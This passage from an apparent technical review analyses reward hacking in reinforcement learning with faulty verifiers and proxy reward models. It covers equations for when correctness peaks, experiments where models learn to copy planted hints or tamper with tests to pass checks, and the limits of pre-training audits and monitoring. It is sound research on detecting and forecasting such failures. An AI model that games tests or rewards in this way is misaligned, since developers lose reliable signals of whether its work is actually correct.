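A rubric score can also peak for reasons unrelated to exploitation. In *Autorubric* (2026), the score on held-out prompts reached 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. The training reward also fell, from an average of 0.825 in the third pass through the data to 0.698 in the fifth. A developer watching this proxy could have stopped training in time without any gold labels.

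## When a pass/fail reward rises while correctness falls

Faulty verifiers have so far slowed improvement, ended it early or reversed it, sometimes on the same set of problems. The outcome depends largely on whether a verifier makes its mistakes at random or passes the same wrong responses every time. Simple mathematical models of training suggest that random mistakes shouldn't make correctness peak, but repeated ones can.

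### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze a verifier that passes every correct response with one fixed probability, the true-positive rate, and every wrong response with another, the false-positive rate. They summarize its quality by the difference:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, one that passes responses at random has a J of 0, and one that passes wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones has a negative J.

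They assume training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Let w be the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. Writing a prime for the rate of change during training, they find

w′ = −η (J/σ) [w(1 − w)]²

Here η is the learning rate, J is the difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong responses, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which GRPO divides. The factor w(1 − w) appears once because the algorithm learns from the contrast between correct and wrong responses, and there is little contrast when nearly all responses are correct or nearly all are wrong. It appears a second time because a model's probabilities change slowly when they are close to 0 or 1.

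Every term except J is positive, so correctness rises steadily without a peak if J is positive and falls from the start if J is negative. Noise that leaves J positive only slows the improvement, which agrees with the decimal sums, where random errors mostly delayed learning.

A positive J is a weak requirement. The verifier in the earlier example passes 1 per cent of wrong responses and has a J of 0.99, so correctness rises even on a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, where most passing responses are wrong. But learning starts very slowly on such a problem, because [w(1 − w)]² is about one in a million, compared with one in sixteen for a problem that the model solves half the time.

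Rad and colleagues extend the equation to problems with several distinct right and wrong approaches. The extension adds a factor that depends on how evenly the model spreads its attempts among those approaches. The factor is always positive, so it changes the speed but not the direction.

With a KL penalty, accuracy instead levels off where the pull of the reward balances the penalty. Noise weakens that pull, so it can lower the final accuracy as well as delay reaching it, but it still doesn't make accuracy peak and then fall.

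### A test with artificial noise

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program's tests, then randomly flipped the pass/fail verdict with chosen probabilities. Training lasted two passes through the data (1,410 steps), with no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of 594 separate problems on a single attempt. The results are averages of five runs.

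| J | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The sign of J predicted the direction in every case, but the speeds fit less well. At the starting accuracy, the equation implies that the run with a J of −0.1 should move about a fifteenth as fast as the run with exact verdicts. Instead, it lost nearly all its accuracy in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer responses that ran into the length limit. The training software gave such responses no reward, which would have lowered J further.

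The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 also gave different results, as passing 70 per cent of wrong programs did more harm than rejecting 70 per cent of correct ones. The researchers relate this to their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas predict the opposite, with faster final progress when the verifier rejects no correct programs. Conditions at the start of training explain the difference better. At 12.8 per cent accuracy, σ is 0.44 for the verifier that passes wrong programs and 0.19 for the one that rejects correct programs. Dividing by the smaller σ makes learning 2.3 times as fast, and the measured gains differ by a factor of 1.8.

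For every positive J, accuracy rose throughout training. In theory, the noisy runs should eventually catch up with the run that used exact verdicts, but two passes through the data are too few to show whether they do.

### Errors that repeat

The equation for w treats all wrong responses to a problem as equally likely to pass, which isn't true of a test suite. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, therefore divide responses into three fixed groups, correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses, which the model produces with probabilities G, H and N. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response and never changes, and that training follows the exact gradient of the reward in very small steps.

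J is no longer a reliable guide. The false-positive rate is now the share of wrong responses that are accepted errors, or H/(1 − G), which gives

J = 1 − H/(1 − G) = N/(1 − G)

J is above zero as long as the verifier rejects anything, so a developer could measure a positive J throughout a run in which correctness was falling.

Moya and colleagues track two other quantities. The acceptance rate p = G + H is the average proxy reward. The share of accepted responses that are wrong is q = H/p. Correctness is then p(1 − q), and differentiating it gives

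G′ = (1 − q)p′ − p q′

So correctness falls when

p q′ > (1 − q) p′

The left-hand side is the correctness lost because errors make up more of what the verifier accepts, and the right-hand side is the correctness gained because it accepts more responses.

The same increase in q can be harmless early in training but reduce correctness later. If q rises from 20 to 25 per cent while acceptance rises from 50 to 60 per cent, correctness improves from 40 to 45 per cent. If q rises by the same amount while acceptance rises only from 90 to 92 per cent, correctness drops from 72 to 69 per cent. Acceptance can't exceed 100 per cent, so its growth must eventually slow. If q is still rising at that stage, correctness may peak and fall.

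The condition also explains why training can do damage that selection can't. When a developer samples programs until one passes, the model stays the same, so q on any one task is constant and q′ is zero. Reinforcement learning can change which passing programs the model is likely to write, and so change q.

### A calculation with three responses

The smallest useful case is one problem with one correct response, one error that the pass/fail check accepts, and one response that it rejects. Each response has its own adjustable score, and a *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Moya and colleagues use this set-up to illustrate how an accepted error can become more probable than the correct response.

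Following the gradient of the reward raises the correct response's score at the rate G(1 − p) and the accepted error's at the rate H(1 − p). Both responses earn the same reward, but the more common one gains faster because the model samples it more often. The rejected response's score falls at the rate p(1 − p). Converting scores to probabilities gives

G′ = G(1 − p) [G − G² − H² + p(1 − p)]

The terms outside the brackets are positive, so correctness rises when the bracket is positive and falls when it is negative. If the model starts with 30 per cent correct responses and 10 per cent accepted errors, the bracket starts at 0.44 and never becomes negative. If it starts with 10 per cent correct responses and 30 per cent accepted errors, the bracket starts at 0.24 but later turns negative. At 20 per cent correct responses and 75 per cent accepted errors, the bracket is already −0.36.

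The next table follows the first two cases through training. The figures come from solving the equations, not from an experiment.

| Acceptance rate | Correct, starting from 30% correct and 10% accepted errors | Correct, starting from 10% correct and 30% accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% | 10% |
| 69% | 57% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% |
| 99% | 95% | 4% |

The proxy reward follows exactly the same curve over time in both runs, so a developer who saw only the reward couldn't tell them apart. Whichever kind of passing response is more common at the start takes over. If correct responses and accepted errors start out equally common, both level off at 50 per cent.

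Whenever accepted errors start out more common, correctness eventually falls towards zero. How much it rises first, and when it starts to fall, depend on the starting frequencies. These peaks are calculated in the same way.

| Correct at the start | Accepted errors at the start | Highest correctness | Acceptance rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 33% | 89% |
| 10% | 30% | 12.5% | 69% |
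| 1% | 3% | 4.5% | 58% |
| 20% | 75% | 20% | 95% (start) |

In this model, a developer who found that correctness peaked at 69 per cent acceptance on one problem would lose part of the available gain by stopping at the same rate on the problem in the first row. On the problem in the last row, any training would reduce correctness. Starting frequencies can differ this much between two tasks even if the model being trained, the training algorithm and the style of verifier are the same.

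Even with the same verifier and starting model, correctness can also peak or level off depending on how the algorithm updates the model. If the probabilities of equally rewarded responses always grew by the same percentage, the ratio of correct responses to accepted errors would never change, and correctness would rise to G/(G + H) and stay there. Starting from 10 per cent correct and 30 per cent accepted errors, it would level off at 25 per cent instead of peaking at 12.5. A developer who samples until a program passes faces the same ceiling. Rad and colleagues derive an update of this kind by penalizing each step for its KL divergence from the current model.

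### When responses share parameters

A real language model's responses all depend on the same weights rather than on separate scores, so an update that makes one response more probable changes the probabilities of many others. The starting frequencies alone then no longer determine the outcome.

Moya and colleagues give a condition that covers this case. For each group of responses, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in which a change to the weights raises that probability fastest. The share of accepted errors, q, grows when

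(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

They call the last term, q |s_H − s_G|², *hack bias*. Accepted errors are a share q of the rewarded responses and pull each update towards themselves in that proportion. Hack bias is never negative, and it grows with q if the gradients stay the same. This can create a feedback loop in which more accepted errors strengthen the pull towards more of them.

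The other term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It measures whether learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. Suppose a model's rejected programs tend to be long, its correct programs are shorter, and programs that only store the expected answers are shortest. Learning to write shorter programs then favours the programs that store answers, so leakage is positive. If instead rejected programs handle almost no special cases, accepted errors handle some, and correct programs handle all of them, learning to handle more special cases favours the correct programs. Leakage is then negative and works against the hack bias.

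In the three-response example, leakage is always −1 and hack bias is 2q, so errors make up a growing share of accepted responses when they already exceed half of them. Shared parameters can move this threshold. Moya and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial task with eight prompts, 48 possible responses per prompt, and a model that scored responses by four shared features. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, which puts the threshold at one quarter. The verifier accepted two thirds of responses before training.

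When errors made up 10 per cent of accepted responses at the start, correctness rose throughout. At 30 per cent it rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout. Replacing the fixed features with a small neural network did not change these three outcomes.

The researchers then kept the starting share at 30 per cent and changed only the features of the rejected responses.

| Leakage at the start | Hack bias at the start | Correctness during training |
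|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.2 | Brief rise, then decline |
| −1 | 1.2 | Longer rise, then decline |
| −3 | 1.2 | Rise throughout |

All three runs began with the same frequencies of correct responses and accepted errors, so counting accepted errors before training is useful but not enough to predict a peak. The planted-phrase experiment with decimal sums supports this, since its outcome depended both on how common a phrase was and on whether it tended to accompany correct answers.

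### A language model that copies a hint

Moya and colleagues also tested whether correctness falls in a language model, where updates are large and noisy. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table and write out the resulting 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying it always produced a wrong answer that passed.

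They first trained Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers with a wrong ending, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses per round and no KL penalty. The table gives averages on test prompts over five runs for two versions of the mixture.

| | 40% of examples with a wrong ending | 20% of examples with a wrong ending |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, before and after GRPO | 69.5% → 99.4% | 80.5% → 98.8% |
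| Correct, before and after GRPO | 30.5% → 2.2% | 31.2% → 0.5% |
| Share of accepted responses that were wrong | 56.2% → 97.8% | 61.2% → 99.5% |

Correctness fell almost to zero after 320 sampled responses. The three-response model would have predicted a much smaller loss. Starting from the frequencies in the first column, correctness would first have risen and would still have been about 28 per cent when acceptance reached 99.4 per cent. The results probably differ because copying the hint works on every prompt. An update that makes copying more likely on one prompt makes it more likely on all of them, whereas the correct digits differ from prompt to prompt. Similarly, one way of tampering with the files worked on all of Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles.

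The experiment shows that the mechanism works in a language model, but not how often it would arise by accident, because the researchers put the hint in the prompt and taught the model to copy it before reinforcement learning began.

They also repeated the training while comparing some or all of the accepted responses with the full correct answer, and adjusted each update to make the errors they found less probable. Starting from the first mixture, correctness on the test prompts reached 97.2 per cent when they checked every accepted response and 95.2 per cent when they checked a quarter. The collapse therefore wasn't caused by a limit on what the model could learn.

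### Four shapes, and a wrong score that does no harm

Optimizing a faulty proxy doesn't always make true reward rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true reward can change as optimization increases under best-of-n and similar methods: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. Qwen's accuracy on the decimal sums fell and then rose during training when the word "python" earned a pass only 80 per cent of the time.

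They rank the starting model's responses by proxy score and examine how average quality changes from the lowest percentile to the highest. At large n, true reward depends on the quality of the very highest-scoring responses. If quality drops among those responses, true reward eventually falls, even if the proxy ranks ordinary responses perfectly.

True reward can change direction more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues claim that it can't, whatever the relation between quality and proxy score. Suppose that a response is good only if its proxy score falls between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th. The response with the highest proxy score is then good 71 per cent of the time when chosen from 25, about 10 per cent when chosen from 1,000, and almost always when chosen from 100,000. Quality also rose, fell and recovered on the sponge riddle in Gao and colleagues' study.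 The four shapes cover every case only if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Otherwise, a developer who sees true reward fall can't be sure that it will keep falling.

They also use the slope of quality at the lowest percentile to determine whether true reward rises at first. But a single sample can come from any percentile, so the initial direction of true reward depends on quality across the whole range. For best-of-n, true reward rises at first if its covariance with the logarithm of the percentile is positive, much like the covariance rule for the legal answers.

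The analysis assumes that no two responses have the same proxy score, but a pass/fail verifier gives many responses the same score. With such a verifier, the correctness of best-of-n on a single problem can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay level as n grows. J determines which of these happens, even if the errors repeat, because a positive J means that passing responses are more often correct than failing ones.

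A proxy can even be wrong about every response without creating a peak. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a score that always equals the true reward plus a constant. A judge who adds two points to every answer scores them all wrongly but still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n always picks the best answer. The constant has no effect in GRPO either. Similarly, the access-policy verifier with a missing rule did no clear harm by scoring explanations too low.

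## What predicts the peak on a new task

The table below sets out the main cases, with each location in the study's own units.

| Task | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Optimizer | Did a peak appear? | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Gao and colleagues) | Learned reward model | Larger reward model | Best-of-n, reinforcement learning | Yes | At higher KL for larger proxies and for reinforcement learning |
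| Forum summaries (Rafailov and colleagues) | The model's implicit reward | GPT-4's preferences | Direct alignment | In most settings | A quarter of the way through the data, with wide KL budgets |
| Grade-school mathematics (Cobbe and colleagues) | Learned verifier | Answer key | Best-of-n | Yes | 400 solutions |
| School and competition mathematics (Brown and colleagues) | Off-the-shelf reward model | Answer key | Best-of-n | No, a plateau | From about 100 solutions |
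| Competition mathematics (Khatri and colleagues) | Answer checker | The same checker on new problems | Reinforcement learning | No | None in 7,400 steps |
| Competition mathematics (Huang and colleagues) | Fine-tuned verifier | GPT-4o | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Some time after 450 iterations |
| Competition mathematics (Shafayat and colleagues) | Agreement with the model's own majority answer | Answer key | Reinforcement learning | Yes | 400–600 steps |
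| Decimal sums (Egashira and colleagues) | Checker with planted errors | Exact checker | Reinforcement learning | Plateau or collapse, depending on the error | Plateau from about step 50 with near-misses |
| Short Python problems (Zhang) | About 3 tests | About 105 extra tests | Reinforcement learning | No | None in 400 steps |
| Number puzzles (Khalifa and colleagues) | A test the model can edit | The original puzzle | Reinforcement learning | In some models | When tampering took hold, often within 100 steps |
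| C compiler (Zhao and colleagues) | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Repeated revision | In one run | 53% of visible tests passed |
| Software bugs (Qwen Team) | Project tests | Tests and a monitor | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Late in training, step not given |
| Access decisions (Arunkumar and colleagues) | Sufficiency of cited features | Exact faithfulness | Reinforcement learning | A fall, perhaps after a rise | Within 150 steps |
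| Legal questions (Sahoo and Shenk) | Style score | Answer key | Reinforcement learning | A fall, perhaps after a small rise | Before step 30 |
| Medicine (Yang and colleagues) | Rubric with a weak judge | Stronger judge | Reinforcement learning | Yes | About step 240 |
| Science (Yang and colleagues) | Rubric with a weak judge | Stronger judge | Reinforcement learning | Yes | About step 200 |

Three rows of the table cover competition mathematics. One shows no peak and two show peaks under different rewards, so the kind of task alone isn't enough to predict the peak. To isolate the effect of the task, an experiment would have to keep the model, the optimizer and the method of building the proxy the same, and locate the peak in several domains. The last two rows come closest, but medicine and science are related domains, and most settings had only one run.

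Yang and colleagues also varied the reward within medicine, by leaving out different fractions of the rubric or by giving more weight to criteria on which responses differed. The highest gold score stayed between 30.6 and 31.5 per cent, while the average over steps 400 to 600 ranged from 27.0 to 30.1 per cent. On that task, a developer could have used one version of the reward to predict the height of the peak under another, but not how far the gold score would fall with further training.

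### How common accepted errors are at the start

If accepted errors are already common, training can amplify them before it improves anything else. In Moya and colleagues' artificial task, raising the initial share of errors among accepted responses was enough to change the path of true reward from a steady rise to a rise followed by a fall, and, at higher shares, to a steady fall.

Developers can estimate this before training. For the planted-phrase experiment, Egashira and colleagues sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained model, 16 for each of 640 problems, and counted how often each phrase occurred.

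Training samples far more responses than an audit does. One of their runs produced 256 responses at each of 500 steps, or 128,000 in all. If an exploitable error occurs once in 100,000 responses, an audit of 10,240 has a 10 per cent chance of including it, while the training run has a 72 per cent chance even if the error never becomes more common. A clean audit therefore doesn't prove that no exploitable error will appear in training, though a single rewarded example may not be enough to start a collapse.

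A verifier could also become less reliable as the model improves during training, so its initial error rate can go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that correctly rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's.

### Whether the exploit gets in the way of the task

The decimal sums gave the clearest evidence that it matters whether a rewarded phrase tends to accompany correct or wrong answers. Rewarding a phrase that tended to accompany correct answers led to a plateau, while rewarding a common phrase that tended to accompany wrong answers led to a collapse.

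Gupta and Joshi summarize the result by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of a phrase's initial frequency and its conditional advantage. The four phrases tabulated earlier don't fit that rule. Their products are 0.033, 0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, and their final accuracies are 68, 72, 89 and 2 per cent, respectively. As the product falls, accuracy rises and then drops almost to zero. A developer needs to know the two quantities separately, and measuring the conditional advantage requires gold labels because it depends on which responses are correct.

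The same exploit can also lower the score on one task but not on another. In the access-policy experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, citing nearly every feature lowered a model's score on the artificial policies but not on the real ones. On the real policies, about 70 per cent of the features it cited were relevant anyway, and its citations covered 96.5 per cent of the best-matching reason.

How the gold reward changes during training depends heavily on what it includes. In medicine, leaving out half of the rubric during training raised the share of context-awareness criteria met at step 600 from 31.3 to 44.0 per cent, but the share of communication criteria met rose only from 35.4 to 35.9 per cent. Exploitation had apparently harmed awareness of the patient's context more than clear communication, so a developer whose gold reward mostly measured communication would have seen a milder decline.

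Conflict between the proxy and the true reward isn't enough to produce a peak, though. In Zhang's experiment, every accepted error failed the extra tests, yet accuracy held up, probably because the errors had no trick in common.

### How far the proxy's data covers the new prompts

A learned reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data. Aouad and colleagues quantified this by deriving a rule that the KL budget should be about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of them usable for each prompt.

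Suppose a developer has 50,000 comparisons for each of two tasks, writing customer-service replies and writing contract clauses. For a given prompt, 1 in 20 responses from the pool is suitable on the first task, and 1 in 1,000 on the second.

| | Customer service | Contract clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that suit a prompt (p) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| pM | 2,500 | 50 |
| Recommended KL budget | 7.8 nats | 3.9 nats |
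| The same budget in best-of-n samples | about 6,800 | about 135 |
| Largest possible gain at that budget | 4.0σ | 2.8σ |

If the developer carried the 7.8-nat budget over to contracts, the largest possible gain there would rise only from 2.8σ to 3.0σ. Optimizing beyond about 4.6 nats would increase exposure to the proxy's errors with no further gain possible. The developer would need 2.5 million comparisons to justify the larger budget on contracts.

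These figures are upper limits, and the theory guarantees much less. To prove that a proxy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use all the comparisons on a small pool of √(2M) responses, comparing every pair. Here the pool would hold 316 responses. About 16 of them would suit a customer-service prompt, which guarantees useful optimization up to about log 16, or 2.8 nats. On average, fewer than one would suit a contract prompt, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The rule is better for predicting which way the peak should move than where it will be.

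A reward model's accuracy on familiar data doesn't predict where true reward will peak on a new task. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* studies reward models that judge creative writing and give their verdicts as text.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used a learned gold model to judge the results. Reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict did better on a fixed test set than those that didn't, but they usually did worse when they supplied the reward in training. Some partly trained reward models also gave better results than the finished ones. Accuracy on examples like those in the training data did not by itself predict how useful a reward model would be.

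### Difficulty and length

Most of the evidence suggests that true reward peaks earlier on hard problems. Shafayat and colleagues' self-trained model collapsed on the full set of competition problems but not on the easiest third. Yu and colleagues' searches on hard problems worked best when they barely used the verifier.

The verifier without reference answers that Gupta and Joshi cite suggests one reason, which is that the same verifier could help on easy problems and do harm on hard ones. It rejected 49 per cent of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6 per cent on the easiest quarter. The survey doesn't break down the rate of passing wrong responses in the same way, so combining the two rates is hypothetical. Suppose that on the hardest problems the verifier passed 83 per cent of wrong responses, its rate with the stronger model. J would then be 0.51 − 0.83 =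 −0.32, and by Rad and colleagues' equation correctness would fall from the start. If on the easiest problems it passed 32 per cent, its rate with the weak model, J would be 0.994 − 0.32 = 0.67 and correctness would rise.

A harder problem can also delay the best-of-n peak, because if accepted errors stay equally common, it takes more samples for a correct response to turn up. A weak model may also be unable to exploit the reward. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on the sufficiency reward from a starting score of 0.672, it ended only 0.017 below the run with the exact reward, within the margin of error. For a better-prepared version that started at 0.764, the gap was 0.087. The relevant measure is probably difficulty relative to the model, which changes whenever the developer changes models.

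The evidence on length is weaker. Zhao and colleagues' trend with code size doesn't separate the effect of length from the effects of programming language and test density, and output limits may partly explain the declines on legal and scientific answers.

### How heavy the tail of the proxy's error is

A proxy can have a low average error and still enormously overrate rare responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail to stop a policy from exploiting these responses.

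Suppose the optimized model behaves exactly like the starting model 99 per cent of the time, and the other 1 per cent of the time it gives a response that the proxy overrates by at least t. The proxy reward rises by about t/100, while true quality barely changes. The KL divergence between the two models depends on how rarely the starting model gave such responses.

| Size of the error (t) | Rise in proxy reward | KL if errors above t have probability 1/t² | KL if they have probability e⁻ᵗ |
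|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 nats | 0.9 nats |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.22 nats | about 10,000 nats |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the proxy reward can grow ten-thousandfold while KL stays below 0.25 nats, so no fixed KL penalty prevents this growth. KL grows as fast as the proxy reward with the light tail in the last column, so a penalty can outweigh the gain from the exploit. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, the true quality of the best model under the penalty becomes arbitrarily high as the penalty weakens.

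They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. Heavy tails therefore don't explain the peaks that Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models. A more likely cause is that those models make their worst mistakes on poor or strange responses, so error and quality are related.

Heavy tails also cannot explain a peak under a pass/fail reward, because no error is larger than one. They matter more for scores without an upper limit, such as measured speed-up, where a timing bug could make a program look a thousand times faster.

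### Forecasting the curve from repeated ratings

None of these features gives a number for the peak. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) try to forecast the start of the gold reward curve before optimization begins.

The developer collects a few hundred responses, scores each with the proxy, and asks at least two people to rate each one. Optimization then appears as a reweighting of these responses, in which each one's weight is multiplied by e^(tr), where r is its proxy score and t the strength of optimization. This reweighting gives the highest average proxy score for any given KL. For a small KL of K nats, the average human rating changes by approximately

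A√K + BK

Let j be a response's human rating minus the average rating, and z its proxy score in standard deviations from the mean. The coefficients are

A = √2 E[jz]

B = E[jz²] − (2/3) E[jz] E[z³]

A is large when better responses get higher scores. The first part of B compares responses with extreme scores to those in the middle, and it is negative when the extreme ones are worse than average. The second part corrects for lopsided scores, because when a few responses score far above the rest, shifting weight towards them raises KL more.

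Repeated ratings are needed because people disagree. In most of the tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the other raters' average as the gold reward. If the same ratings had served as both, a rater's random errors would have looked like agreement between the proxy and the gold reward.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30 per cent of the responses in each dataset, predicted the gain on the other 70 per cent, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The next table gives the results at 0.10 nats. Gains are on each dataset's own rating scale.

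| Responses and proxy | Actual gain | Average error, using A and B | Average error, using A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human rater | 0.215 | 8% of the gain | 14% |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 17% | 24% |
| Translations, human rater | 0.852 | 10% | 15% |
| Stories, human rater | 0.333 | 4% | 5% |

These forecasts are good, but simpler curve-fitting on the same ratings did about as well. The test was also fairly easy, because the two groups of responses could share prompts and come from the same systems.

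The larger problem is that choosing the better of two responses already amounts to 0.19 nats when no scores tie, which is outside the range they checked. Only 4 of the 2,101 best-of-n settings they examined fell inside that range.

The forecast was much less accurate for actual training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with DPO to an average KL of 0.04 nats, gained 0.021 on a second reward model, about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same KL. The forecast missed the gain by 0.017 on average, which is hardly better than predicting no gain.

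The coefficients carried over only partly between datasets. Using A and B from one dataset to predict another was always more accurate than forecasting no gain, but adding ratings from the new dataset reduced the error further. When coefficients from summaries were applied to translations, the added ratings cut the error from 0.044 to 0.026. A developer can start with the old coefficients and correct them with new ratings, for example by having 300 responses rated a second time.

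Choi and colleagues warn against using the forecast to compute the peak, since a negative B shows only that gains are starting to slow. With d = √K, the forecast has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with a = A and b = −B, so the computed peak would be at A²/(4B²) nats.

The predicted peak depends heavily on B. The formula puts the peak at 10 nats if the B term cancels 5 per cent of the A term at 0.10 nats, but at 2.5 nats if it cancels 10 per cent. B isn't known that precisely. In a quarter to a half of the splits, its confidence interval included zero, so the data there didn't establish that the curve bends downward at all. A few outliers can also ruin the estimate. After the researchers gave 1 per cent of the stories extremely high proxy scores, their estimates of B were almost unrelated to the original ones.

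### What audits can predict before training

Pass/fail rewards need a different kind of forecast, and three studies seem to disagree about whether checking a verifier in advance is any use.

| Study | What the researchers measured before training | What it predicted | What it didn't predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arunkumar and colleagues | How often the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, whether its scores are too high on average, and how often rewards tie in a short pilot run | The type of outcome | The size of the damage |
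| Zhang | The share of the model's passing programs that fail extra tests | Which tasks would produce accepted errors | Loss of accuracy |
| Egashira and colleagues | The share of wrong answers that the checker passes | | Whether accuracy would level off or collapse |

Arunkumar and colleagues present their result as an answer to Egashira and colleagues' negative one, with selection error succeeding where the error rate had failed. For a pass/fail verifier, however, the two are nearly the same thing. Take one correct and one wrong response at random. The verifier ranks them wrongly if it rejects the correct one and passes the wrong one, and they tie if both get the same verdict. Counting ties as half gives

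selection error = (false-positive rate + false-negative rate) / 2 = (1 − J) / 2

If developers measure selection error on the model's own responses, it has the same weakness as the error rate. For example, the one-sided near-miss checker had a lower initial selection error than the two-sided checker but led to lower final accuracy.

The access-policy audit did better because its rewards were mostly graded rather than pass/fail, and because the researchers wrote the test explanations themselves. They included some explanations padded to cite every feature, so the audit covered that exploit before the model had learned to use it. A developer who didn't think of padding and left those explanations out would have overrated the sufficiency reward. The planted word "python" is similarly easy to catch only if somebody thinks of testing it.

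Selection error was also not enough without the other two measurements. The recall-only reward and the one that misread 15 per cent of features had similar selection errors, but only the first led the model to pad its explanations. The recall-only reward differed in that its scores were too high on average.

The researchers informally expected the model to exploit the language-model judge, because the judge gave the starting model 0.884 when the model's true score was 0.731. The audit corrected that expectation. On the constructed explanations, the judge ranked well and scored slightly too low, and training against it did no measurable harm. The researchers wrote down seven sets of predictions before running the replications, but amended two after seeing some data.

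Zhang's finding doesn't contradict either of the others. That audit compared the original tests with extra ones, and on 313 of the 378 tasks the two suites had no test in common. It measured how often the model would earn reward for wrong code, and training confirmed the result. It didn't measure whether the errors share a trick, and whether they then spread depends on that.

An audit can tell a developer which tests to repair and which rewards to avoid, but none of the three shows where true reward peaks. Gupta and Joshi say that checks on a fixed set of responses may understate the risk, because training moves the model towards responses the checks didn't cover. They note that nobody has measured this directly.

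### Why the new task needs some gold labels

Moya and colleagues prove that no method of watching the training run for signs of trouble can work in general, so developers can't always rely on monitoring in place of a forecast.

The argument compares a situation in which every response that passes the verifier is correct with one in which some passing responses are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the model receives the same rewards and trains in the same way. Any alarm that goes off in 90 per cent of runs with accepted errors will therefore also go off in 90 per cent of runs without them, even if the developer records every response, probability, gradient and weight.

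Even when we know that some passing responses are wrong, the record alone can't reliably show which ones. For any particular passing response, there is a possible situation in which a method based only on the record mislabels it at least half the time. No automatic adjustment based on the record, including a penalty for drifting, can guarantee fewer wrong responses that pass without also risking fewer correct ones.

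The proof allows any passing response to be wrong, but developers usually know more than that. They can see without an answer key, for example, that a single brace doesn't solve a mathematics problem. But that judgment relies on information about correctness that isn't in the training record. The jump in KL that accompanied collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' runs was a useful sign because they had compared it with an answer key. On a new task, a developer would have to check again that a jump in KL indicates collapse.

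The number of labels needed depends on what the developer wants to know. If a verifier never rejects correct responses, the developer only needs to check the ones that pass. If 100 of those are all correct, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3 per cent of passing responses are wrong.

Locating a peak takes more labels. In the earlier example, correctness fell from 72 to 69 per cent as the share of errors among passing responses rose from 20 to 25 per cent. The developer would have to label about 1,300 passing responses at each of the two checkpoints for that drop in correctness to equal two standard errors. A fall from 72 to 52 per cent would need only about 35 at each.

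With a learned reward model, Gao and colleagues' formula can estimate the peak from two measurements. Suppose that best-of-n gains 0.6 points of gold reward at 1 nat and 0.9 at 4 nats. The formula then gives a = 0.75 and b = 0.15, which puts the peak at about 6 nats. If the second gain were 1.0 instead, the peak would be at about 12 nats. A small measurement error can double the estimate, but if the formula holds, stopping at half or twice the right KL would still keep more than 80 per cent of the maximum gain.
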